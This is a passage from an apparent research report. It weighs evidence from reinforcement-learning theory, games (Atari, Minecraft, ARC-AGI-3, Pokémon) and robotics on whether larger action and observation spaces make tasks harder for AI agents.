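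*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. It treats writing an answer as a series of actions, with a reward if the final answer is correct. The value of each action is the probability of reaching a correct answer if the model chooses every later action at random. The paper proves that always taking the action with the highest value is optimal in this setting. This works because, as long as a correct answer is still reachable, at least one next action has a value above zero, so taking the highest-valued action keeps a correct answer reachable.

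A large action space is still hard to search. If only one 20-token answer is correct and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, random writing finds it on average once in 10^100 attempts. The values would identify the right answer, but nobody could estimate them by random play. This is the same problem as the combination lock, with a small k and an enormous m.

### Testing a task with untrained networks

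Calculating the effective horizon requires a full map of the environment. In *Policy Information Capacity*, Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure of difficulty that requires only the ability to play the task. They generated 56,000 neural networks with random settings and let each play 1,000 episodes of a task without training. They then converted each episode's total reward into a probability that the episode counted as optimal.

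Policy-optimal information capacity measures how much learning which network played an episode reduces our uncertainty about whether the episode was optimal. If half the networks always succeed and half always fail, we can predict the outcome perfectly from the network, and the capacity is one bit. The capacity is zero if every network succeeds half the time by luck, because knowing the network doesn't help us predict the outcome. A high capacity means that good policies are common enough to find and reliable enough to recognise.

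The researchers compared this measure with how well learning algorithms did on 13 standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated body run. For each task, they averaged the scores of 10 to 23 algorithms or settings and put the results on a common scale.

| Property of the task | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Policy-optimal information capacity | 0.81 |
| Size of the action space | −0.54 |
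| Episode length | −0.45 |
| Size of the observation space | −0.43 |

Scores tended to be lower on tasks with larger spaces, as the capability claim predicts. But with only 13 tasks, the correlations for all three measures of size could be due to chance. The correlation for action space size came closest to statistical significance. If there were no real relationship, one that strong would still appear 5.5% of the time.

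Two features of the comparison make the effect of size hard to judge. The action-space figures count separate choices in some tasks (two for balancing the pole) and continuous dimensions in others (17 for a simulated humanoid). The researchers also trained larger bodies for longer, and in their own runs the humanoid got ten million steps while a one-legged hopper got one million. The extra training made up for some of the difficulty that size adds, so the scores don't show all of it.

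Size can still be misleading for individual tasks. The humanoid agent observes 376 numbers and controls 17 dimensions, and the average score was 0.47. In Mountain Car, a beginner's exercise, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Its agent observes two numbers and has three actions, yet the average score was only 0.49. Random driving almost never gets the car to the top, so the agent has almost no successes to learn from.

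Furuta and colleagues also changed the reward in Reacher, a task in which a simulated arm has to touch a target. In one version, the agent lost a point for every step it spent more than a set distance from the target. With the same arm, controls and observations, PPO scored 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1 when that distance was 0.01, and 0.59 when it was 0.15.

Information capacity describes a task's difficulty for an untrained network, but a task can become easier or harder as learning proceeds. The researchers did not test the measure on tasks with image observations. It also becomes uninformative when every random network fails, which is likely for a task such as completing an expense claim. Even the humanoid task had a capacity of only 0.00005, compared with 0.15 for balancing the pole.

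### Adding and removing actions

The cleanest way to measure how an action space affects learning is to change only the action space. GORP's formula shows why the effect depends on which actions change. Suppose a designer gives every button in a game an exact duplicate. Over 50 steps, the number of possible action sequences rises by a factor of 2^50, about 10^15. But random play does no worse than before, so if GORP only has to look one step ahead, it needs roughly twice as many trials.

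A single harmful action can slow learning far more. If we add a fifth button to the four-button maze that ends the game immediately, a random player survives 14 presses about once in 23 attempts, and 50 presses about once in 70,000. Nearly all of the learner's games would then end too early to teach it anything. This may be why designers often remove or hide actions by hand, as in the StarCraft II exercise from *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The practice continues in work on driving agents, including *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025).

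Furuta and colleagues' results include something close to an experiment on how a larger action space affects learning. Mountain Car comes in a version with three actions (push left, push right or do nothing) and a version in which the agent can choose any force in between. The researchers ran the same 15 settings of two learning methods on both versions. Thirteen of the 15 reached the hilltop at least some of the time with three actions, compared with six with continuous force.

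The continuous version gives the agent finer control, but it also penalizes effort, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the action space from the effect of the reward. Most of the failures had an average score of exactly zero, which is what a car gets by hardly moving. The agents had apparently learned to save energy before they ever found the hilltop.

### Learning from images and from exact state

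In a simulator, researchers can give an agent either a camera image or the exact numbers behind it, such as the position and speed of every joint. The task and the actions stay the same, so any difference in performance comes from the observations.

Furuta and colleagues reproduce results from 2020 for three simulated tasks, each scored out of 1,000, after 500,000 steps of training. SAC is a standard algorithm for continuous control. RAD is the same kind of learner, but it trains on randomly altered copies of each image, for example with the edges cropped differently.

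| Task | SAC with exact state | SAC with images | RAD with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cheetah-like body run | 795 | 197 | 728 |
| Reach a target with an arm | 923 | 145 | 955 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 974 | 312 | 974 |

SAC scored between two-thirds and five-sixths lower with images than with exact state. RAD recovered about 90% of the loss on the running task and all of it on the other two. Other methods recovered part of the loss. Some trained the network to compress and reconstruct each image, and one, Dreamer, learned a model of the environment and trained inside it. These methods scored between 305 and 640 on the running task.

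Cropping the images in RAD built in the human knowledge that moving the picture a few pixels to one side doesn't change what the cheetah should do. The observation space stayed the same size, so most of the original penalty came from not knowing which differences between images matter, and a fairly simple trick removed it. The evidence covers only simulated scenes with a single moving body and little else to distract a learner, which are easier than real camera images or crowded screens.

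Theory can explain why the penalty can be so small. Suppose the agent in the maze sees a photograph of its current square, lit differently each time so that no photograph repeats. If it treats every photograph as a new situation, it will never learn anything. But there are still only 25 squares, so if each photograph clearly belongs to one square, the agent has to learn to recognise the squares and then learn what to do in each. How much trial and error it needs depends on the number of hidden states (here, the squares) and how hard they are to recognise, not on the number of possible images.

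Jiang and colleagues made this precise in 2017 with a quantity called the Bellman rank. They proved that a learner can efficiently solve any task with a low Bellman rank. In tasks like the photographed maze, the rank is never larger than the number of hidden states, however many images there are.

The guarantees for SQIRL have a similar form. When the learner keeps a separate entry for every state, the bound that Laidlaw and colleagues proved on the experience needed is proportional to the number of states. When it uses a function that generalises between states, d, a measure of how flexible the function is, replaces the number of states. In the simplest case, the bound is then proportional to d × A^H. A harder recognition problem increases d, and the bound grows in proportion, whereas each extra step of necessary lookahead (H) multiplies the bound by the number of actions (A). On this account,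 an agent needs much less experience to learn with a large observation space than with a large action space combined with a long effective horizon.

These are upper limits, and d can be very large for a neural network. The argument from hidden states also assumes that each image reveals the state, which is false in partially observable tasks such as the maze with the locked door. In such tasks, the agent has to use its whole history of observations, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time.

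Agents with large observation spaces may also need larger networks. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter did a small check of this while working on a safety proof that assumes modelling a larger environment takes more memory. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) both test a rough version of that assumption using a public leaderboard for Gym, a toolkit of practice problems. For each of ten environments, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter took the agents that scored above the median and picked the one with the narrowest network, measured at its widest layer.

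Agents in larger environments tended to have wider networks. Widths ranged from 8 to 24 units where the agent observed two to four numbers, and reached 400 and 1,600 where it observed 24 numbers. The rank correlation between size and width across the ten environments is about 0.90. Two of the sizes look wrong, since Cohen and colleagues list 11 numbers for both a walking robot and a four-legged one, while Furuta and colleagues list 17 and 111. Using the larger figures lowers the correlation slightly, to about 0.85.

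The pattern is suggestive at best, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. People who post to a leaderboard often choose a familiar network width, such as 64, and have no reason to look for the smallest network that works. The two environments with 24 numbers are an ordinary and a hard version of the same walking task. The hard version's network was four times as wide, so terrain mattered as well as size.

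Cohen and colleagues excluded every environment where the agent observes raw pixels, because pixel count is not a sensible measure of an environment's size. The same objection applies to any forecast that measures a computer-using agent's observation space by screenshot resolution.

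## What games show, from Atari to Minecraft and ARC-AGI-3

Games are a good way to check the capability claim against history because they have known controls, a score, and a date when a program first played them well. If larger spaces are harder to master, AI should have mastered the games with few actions first, and between 2015 and 2022 it roughly did. But AI took years to master some games with very few actions, and the leading language models still could not beat a set of small puzzle games in spring 2026.

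### The landmarks in order

| Date | Landmark | Options per step | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | DQN gets at least 75% of a human tester's score in 29 of 49 Atari games | 18 | 38 days of play per game |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, a top Go professional, 4–1 | 362 | 30 million positions from human games, then self-play |
| April 2019 | OpenAI Five beats the Dota 2 world champions 2–0 | 1.8 million | About 45,000 years of self-play |
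| October 2019 | AlphaStar ranks above 99.8% of active StarCraft II players | About 10^26 | 971,000 human games, then 44 days of training against versions of itself |
| March 2020 | Agent57 passes the human benchmark in all 57 standard Atari games | 18 | Up to about 80 billion frames per game |
| June 2022 | VPT makes a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft in 2.5% of attempts | 127 million | 70,000 hours of video, then 14 billion frames of play |

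The methods also differed. DQN learned only from the screen image and the score. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, and it also searched ahead during a match. AlphaStar also relied heavily on human games, but OpenAI Five used none. OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2 that allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

The experience column gives the capability claim some support, since OpenAI Five played about 400,000 times as long as DQN did on each Atari game. But the amount of experience also depends on what a lab can afford, and the second Atari entry, Agent57, does not fit the claim. It needed 80 billion frames, about 42 years of play, for Skiing, a game in which only three actions have any effect.

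### Why some Atari games took five years longer

All Atari games share one joystick and one screen format, so their action and observation spaces have the same nominal sizes, but DQN's results varied widely. In Boxing, where all 18 actions are useful, it scored many times as much as the human tester. In Montezuma's Revenge, which also uses all 18, it scored zero, while the tester scored more than 4,000 points.

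In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground temple and earns the first points by picking up a key. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, jump off, descend further, get past a rolling skull and climb another ladder. A player who falls along the way loses a life. The game gives no points for getting halfway, so a program that presses buttons at random almost never earns any points to learn from. In Boxing, random punches sometimes land, and each punch that lands scores immediately.

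Researchers made progress by changing what the program counted as a reward. In 2016, a DeepMind team gave DQN a bonus for reaching screens it had rarely seen. The program explored 15 rooms of the temple, compared with two without the bonus. In 2018, OpenAI trained a network to predict the output of a second network whose settings were random and fixed. The predictions were poor on unfamiliar screens, so the prediction error served as a novelty bonus. This program averaged about 8,000 points, more than the average human player. Go-Explore, from a team at Uber, kept a record of places it had reached, returned to one of them, and explored from there, scoring more than 40,000 points.

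These methods gave the program a reason to keep going before it scored its first points, without reducing the number of buttons or simplifying the picture. This is what we would expect from the effective horizon. Skiing was hard for a related reason. The game penalizes missed gates only at the end of the run, so the program has to work out which of several thousand earlier movements caused the penalty.

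### Minecraft through three interfaces

The Atari suite holds the controls constant and varies the game. Minecraft allows the reverse comparison because researchers have given programs very different controls for the same game. One common goal is to find a diamond, which requires collecting wood, making a series of better tools, smelting iron and digging deep underground. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes.

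| | VPT (2022) | DreamerV3 (2023) | Voyager (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Keys and mouse, 20 times a second | About 25 ready-made actions, such as "craft a wooden pickaxe" | Programs that call functions such as "mine this block" |
| Observations | Screen image | Small image, plus inventory and health | Text describing nearby blocks, inventory and position |
| Prior knowledge | 70,000 hours of video | None | The training of GPT-4, a language model |
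| Practice in the game | 14 billion frames | 100 million steps | At most 160 rounds of writing and running a program |
| Result | Diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute attempts | Every trained agent found a diamond at some point | Diamond tools in one of three runs |

VPT had to do everything a human player does by hand. To craft an item, it opened a menu and dragged materials into the right slots with the mouse. Even making a crafting table takes a proficient person about 970 consecutive actions.

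Baker and colleagues first paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train a network to infer which keys a player pressed at a given moment from the frames before and after it. They then used this network to label 70,000 hours of online video and trained VPT to imitate the players in it. Finally, they trained VPT in the game itself, rewarding it for each new item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

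Baker and colleagues also varied the network's starting point while keeping the game and controls the same. A network with random initial settings never learned to collect logs reliably, despite the same rewards. One that had first been trained to imitate online videos learned to make furnaces but could not smelt iron. When the agent was also trained to imitate videos about the early game before practicing, it learned to make a diamond pickaxe. It obtained an iron pickaxe in over 80% of attempts, compared with 57% for people with the same goal; diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 15%; and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%, compared with 12%.

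*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, was the first program to find diamonds without human data or a hand-designed series of lessons. It used about 140 times fewer steps in the game than VPT's practice phase. But much of the difference in difficulty came from the controls. A single action replaced all the menu work, and the researchers sped up mining so that the program did not have to hold down the attack button for long. DreamerV3 also had an easier standard to meet, since it only had to find a diamond once during training, while VPT found one in a fifth of its ten-minute games.

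Voyager simplified the game further, although its action space was nominally larger because it wrote programs, and there are far more possible programs than key combinations. It needed the least practice of the three because GPT-4 had already learned how Minecraft works, and the functions its programs called handled walking, aiming and crafting. It also never had to interpret images. Its result is good evidence that a language model can plan a long project in Minecraft, but it doesn't show that the model could have played with a mouse.

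Voyager needed the least practice and VPT the most, with DreamerV3 in between. Judged by the nominal size of the action space, DreamerV3 should have had the easiest task, VPT a harder one and Voyager by far the hardest. The comparison isn't clean, because the learning methods and prior knowledge also differed. Still, this order is hard to explain unless prior knowledge and good ready-made actions can outweigh an enormous increase in the number of options.

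### Mouse and keyboard without practice

Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 returned to the human controls. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it 23 keys and 121 mouse movements, which make about a billion combinations, eight times as many as VPT had. They trained it only on about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing. From these it learned to predict what the screen would show after each action, and then practised inside its own predictions, without playing the real game until the test.

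In 1,000 test games of one hour each, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. A version of VPT that had only imitated people, without practice in the game, usually made nothing more advanced than sticks. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general model of images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games after training on the same recordings. Dreamer 4 found diamonds far less often than the fully trained VPT, but that agent had the equivalent of 22 years of practice.

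Hafner and colleagues say Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT, but that figure counts all 270,000 hours of video that Baker and colleagues originally found. Baker and colleagues trained VPT on the 70,000 hours left after filtering, so the ratio is closer to 28.

One of the Dreamer 4 experiments measured how much data a model needs to learn the controls. The researchers kept all 2,541 hours of video but removed the key and mouse records from most of it. With 100 hours of recorded actions, the model gained 85% of the benefit of having all of them on one measure of how well it predicted the effects of actions, and 100% on another. Baker and colleagues had also found that their agents stopped improving noticeably once the labelling network was trained on about 100 hours of recorded play.

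With hundreds of millions of key and mouse combinations, about 100 hours of examples were enough to learn what the controls do, but learning what to do with them took thousands or tens of thousands of hours of video. This is a serious problem for the simplest form of the capability claim, because the number of controls seems to account for a small share of the data needed. The result depends on people having produced the recordings, since a program exploring at random would rarely press the keys in combinations that achieve anything.

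Later agents have moved between games without changing controls. In November 2025, Google DeepMind presented SIMA 2, which uses the Gemini language model to follow instructions in many 3D games. It takes the screen as input and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. SIMA 2 completed about twice as many tasks as its predecessor, and it also completed some tasks in games it had not trained on, including a research version of Minecraft.

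### Small grids with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games launched in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Each game allows some or all of five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell, which gives at most 4,102 options per step, or 12 bits. A game without the click has at most six options, a third as many as the Atari joystick. A frame has 16,384 bits, about a fourteenth of an Atari frame. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the action space is kept small so that the difficulty lies in the games' logic, not the controls.

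In ARC-AGI-3, the player gets no instructions or stated goal. It has to press keys to see what they do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to do it. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and required every game to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. They also rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. As in Montezuma's Revenge, a program that acts at random will almost never reach a success it can learn from.

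ARC-AGI-3 gives higher scores for using fewer actions. If a typical successful human tester needs h actions for a level and the AI needs a, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, so an AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. An AI that beats the human figure can get a small bonus. The test stops an AI once it has used five times as many actions as the human. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level counts for a fifteenth of the total and the last for a third.

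When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the models, at 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. A model that solved only the first of five levels in every game, at human speed, would have scored 6.7%, so these models rarely got past the introductory level. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI in an earlier preview, which used different games, scored 12.58%. It was a fairly simple image-processing network trained by reinforcement learning.

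The foundation's headline human score of 100% overstates the gap between humans and AI agents. It means at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimated from records of human play on the public games that the average tester would have scored 48%.

The paper *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that models could read the frames and send the actions well enough, but needed a person to supply the right strategy. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% unaided and 97.1% with software that researchers had written around it after studying a few of the public games. In another, it scored 0% with or without the software.

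That changed within six months. On the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7% with the same action and observation spaces.

### What the adapted setup changed

In the standard setup, a model replies with an action and can write notes that it will see on later turns. The setup discards the rest of the model's reasoning after each action and deletes the oldest part of the game record once the record grows too long. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh on every turn, using only its past moves and brief notes.

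OpenAI changed the setup so that the model kept its private reasoning from one action to the next and summarised old material instead of losing it. ARC Prize later added a similar setup, the Provider Adapter, which uses whatever memory features a model's maker has built for it. ARC Prize reports both scores.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
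| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, best result | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's own test. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the same model on the standard setup.

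The adapted setup gave the models no new keys, hints or views of the grid. If a model's retained reasoning counts as part of what it observes, the setup did enlarge the observation space. But the games then became much easier, while the capability claim predicts that a larger observation space makes them harder.

The standard setup is the same for every company's model, and ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should cope with it. The adapted setup is closer to how people use these models, and human testers also remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. The adapted score seems more relevant for forecasting what agents can do in the world, since anyone deploying an agent would leave its memory on.

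With the adapted setup and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote notes in its own compact algebra, recording where objects were, which controls moved them and which moves to make next. In a separate test that let it run code, it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. Once a model has worked out a game's rules, it can search for a solution in its own simulation without using any actions in the game.

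Smaller systems have used much the same approach. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model that runs on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agent tests its guesses about a game with short bursts of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition.

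### Language models in commercial games

In Pokémon, too, the number of buttons is a poor guide to difficulty. The original Game Boy has eight buttons, fewer than the number of actions an Atari joystick allows. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet played *Pokémon Red* in February 2025 and won three of the eight badges a player needs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* that May after about 800 hours, with help from software that read map information from the game's memory. Both attempts came more than five years after AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II. A Pokémon game takes tens of thousands of button presses, and a player who forgets which cave leads where can wander for days.

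By July 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* from the screen image alone. The same model had also won *Slay the Spire*, a card game, by operating a computer, and beaten a randomised daily challenge in the sequel, which came out after the model's training data ended. Yet it scored 7.8% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, which has only 4,102 possible actions, compared with about 2 million possible clicks on a full screen. The results in commercial games come from public streams and individual demonstrations, so they show what the model can do on a good run but not how often it succeeds.

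### How well size predicts the order

Whether AI mastered games in order of their number of options per step depends on how those options are counted. For Atari, Go, Dota 2, StarCraft II and Minecraft, with Atari dated by DQN's 2015 results, the rank correlation between options per step and date is 0.9 rather than 1 because Minecraft came after StarCraft II despite having fewer options. Using the point-and-click count for StarCraft II, about 10^8, raises the correlation to 1.

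If Atari is dated to 2020, when Agent57 became the first program to pass the human benchmark in every game, the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Adding ARC-AGI-3, dated September 2026, gives 0.6 or 0.09, depending on the Atari date. The correlation changes so much with defensible choices of dates and games that the rule is not a strong basis for a forecast.

The order also reflects what researchers chose to work on. DeepMind turned to StarCraft II after Go partly because StarCraft II's action space was much larger. Budgets and computing power grew over the same years. Labs that kept moving to larger games in search of a challenge would have produced roughly this order even if size made no difference to difficulty.

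ARC-AGI-3 has the opposite bias. Its designers kept games that people could solve and random play could not, and they wanted a test that would expose AI's remaining weaknesses. It shows that a game with a tiny action space can be hard, but not that such games usually are. Programs solved most small games easily, so those games never became famous benchmarks.

The record still supports a weaker version of the capability claim. An agent that plays StarCraft II or Minecraft well through a large interface must have substantial skill or knowledge, since untrained networks fail with Minecraft's mouse and keyboard. But mastering a large space does not guarantee that an agent can handle a smaller one, which may be difficult because its rules are unfamiliar or its rewards are rare.

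Games also leave out much of what makes a real task hard. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, as do most of the other games in this section. Nearly all of them can run faster than real time on many computers at once, and a program that loses can start again immediately. OpenAI Five played 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months, which it could not have done if each loss had caused real damage.

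## What robots and driverless cars show

Robots move in real time and wear out, and a bad move can break a dish or injure someone. They have also taken far longer to arrive than people expected. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) collects decades of forecasts of household robots, including a South Korean minister's 2005 prediction that every household in the country would have one by 2020.

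Driverless cars took decades to develop, even though a car has only a few controls. They are therefore a useful test of the capability claim's simple explanation for the delay in humanoid robots, which is that a robot has more joints than a game controller has buttons.

### Why robots are hard to control

A robot's policy usually outputs a target position for every joint many times a second, which is called continuous control, and the motors' electronics calculate the force needed. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) built a pair of cheap arms with 14 dimensions of control and sent them new targets 50 times a second, so a 20-second task takes 1,000 steps. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unrecoverable error, the robot completes only about 37% of such tasks.

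Other difficulties have little to do with the number of joints. Cameras blur when the robot moves, and the robot's own hand often hides the object it is about to grip. Small errors matter more on contact. A gripper a millimetre out of place does no harm in empty air but can jam a plug against its socket. Delays also cause errors, because the robot and its surroundings keep moving while it calculates. A robot walking at one metre per second covers 20 centimetres during a delay of a fifth of a second. Robots also get little practice, because failures take time and cost money.

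Walking is good evidence that the number of joints was not the main obstacle. The *nanoG1* project trained a walking policy for the 29 joints of the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, in 58.9 seconds on a single graphics processor, starting from scratch with no human movements to imitate. The policy practiced only in a simulator, where falls do no damage. Its reward depended on how closely the robot matched a requested speed, so it got frequent feedback.

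OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a hand with 20 controlled joints, nine fewer than the walking robot. Training took about 13,000 years of simulated practice, and the real hand still solved only 20% of the hardest scrambles. The number of joints is far from the only difference between the two projects, because learning methods have improved a great deal since 2019 and OpenAI had to vary the simulated physics so that the skill would carry over to a real hand. But a hand turning a cube is in constant contact with it, and simulators reproduce such contact much less accurately than walking on a flat floor.

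Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, a model from July 2026, performed very differently on two similar tasks with the same robot. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid with five-fingered hands succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. The hardware, action space and observation space were the same for both tasks. Screwing a bulb in is probably harder because the robot has to line up the thread first.

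The shortage of practice, especially practice with contact, therefore seems to explain the slow progress better than the number of dimensions does. According to 智东西's *不只强在硬件！宇树6B具身大脑拿下7项开源SOTA，对标GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Unitree's general-purpose robot model learned from about 2,500 hours of real-robot training. VPT had 70,000 hours of video for Minecraft alone.

### How robot models shrink the problem

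Engineers build most robot foundation models, which are large models trained for many tasks and often for many robots, from models that can already interpret images and text. They call the result a vision-language-action model. To build one, they have to represent movement in a form the original model can output.

The simplest way is to divide each dimension into bins. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained a Google DeepMind model to write robot commands as strings of eight numbers: three to move the hand, three to turn it, one for the gripper and one to end the task. Each number except the stop signal had 256 possible values. RT-2 chose these seven values one at a time, taking account of the earlier ones, instead of choosing once among all 2^56 combinations (the 56 bits counted earlier for a seven-dimensional arm). It succeeded in 62% of tests with unfamiliar objects and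 settings, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had learned mainly from robot data. But the largest version could issue only one to three commands a second.

Bins also work badly for fast movement. At 50 commands a second, each command is almost the same as the last, so a model in training can score well by copying its previous answer, and learns little about the task. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, avoid this by compressing a whole second of motion into tokens:

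1. Describe each joint's path as a sum of slow and fast waves, much as the JPEG format does for images.
2. Round off the size of each wave. Most of the fast ones become zero, because useful robot movements are mostly smooth.
3. Give each common combination of the remaining numbers its own token.

For two robot arms folding a shirt, this reduces a second of motion from 700 tokens to 53, or from 5,600 bits to about 530. Most of the 5,600 bits were there to allow for jerky movements that no one would want a robot to make.

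A model can also predict a chunk of actions at once. Zhao and colleagues compared policies that chose one action at a time with policies that chose 100, enough for two seconds of movement. Average success in simulated tests was 1% with single actions and 44% with chunks of 100. It fell slightly with longer chunks, since a robot can't react to surprises partway through a chunk.

This result counts against measuring difficulty by the number of options per step. With 256 settings per joint, a single action for the two arms takes 112 bits to specify, and a chunk of 100 actions takes 11,200. Chunks were still easier to learn, because the robot had a hundredth as many chances to drift into a position that its human demonstrators had never shown it.

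The last method uses separate models for planning and movement, because a model large enough to plan a chore is usually too slow to steer a hand. Figure, an American humanoid robot maker, reported that the planner in its 2025 system, Helix, ran seven to nine times a second, while a controller about a ninetieth of its size set 35 dimensions of the robot's movement 200 times a second.

In Google DeepMind's (2025) version, the planner can search the web and estimate its own progress, and it gives the controller one instruction at a time in ordinary language. Google DeepMind (2026) extended the controller from a humanoid's upper body to its whole body. The newer system can automate chores with hundreds of steps, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). At 50 commands a second, the controller issues 30,000 commands in a ten-minute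 chore, while the planner works only with a list of instructions.

### Picking parts at Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind announced its next controller in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. It can control a whole humanoid robot, including its hands, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page gives the example of a hand with 22 degrees of freedom.

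Google tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. An Apollo 2 humanoid, made by the American company Apptronik, took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line needed them (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). A planning model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot worked without human control and succeeded 96% of the time. Apptronik's chief executive said that a few weeks of extra training had greatly improved the model, and that performance dropped only slightly on the real lines.

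This is an advance, because factories can tolerate fewer errors than laboratories. But the job was narrow, and the robot used only a small part of what its body can do. Google DeepMind has not disclosed the number of trials or how fast the robot worked. If the 96% refers to individual brackets, a person would still have to fix four in every hundred.

### A humanoid driven by language models

The other November result used general language models not built for robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave models control of a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf and watering plants. Each model got five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten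 new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing the piano, using an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart. The models had the same hands and joints available for every task, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts across all the models.

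What we can conclude about large action spaces from the 61 depends on the commands the models could issue. Artificial Analysis ran them as coding agents, so each model wrote a program that moved the robot. LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, offers two ways to do this. According to its *unitree g1* page, a program can send the robot 29 joint targets at a time, and can also load a ready-made controller that handles walking. Artificial Analysis describes the models as "directly controlling a humanoid", which could fit either arrangement.

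Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. Balancing a humanoid takes corrections many times a second, so ready-made software probably kept the robot upright. If so, the result is good evidence that language models can use a robot's functions well, but only weak evidence that they can control a 29-dimensional action space. Even if the programs did set every joint, the model chose only which program to write, and a loop inside the program produced the joint commands.

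Giving a model fewer commands to choose from does not necessarily help it control a robot. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, on a real two-armed robot. Astra succeeded in 25% of attempts at a simple test when it picked from a list of preset motions, and in 90% of attempts at a harder test when it worked from the camera and controlled the movements itself. The tests were different, so the size of the gap means little, but a preset list is only useful if it contains the motion the task needs.

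Direct control is slow, however. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds to make a single decision, and that one attempt to put a pen in a holder lasted four hours and cost $55. It puts the cycle time for loading parts on a BMW production line at 37 seconds, which would allow Astra about two decisions per part. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* treats a delay of under a second as necessary for operating physical robots safely.

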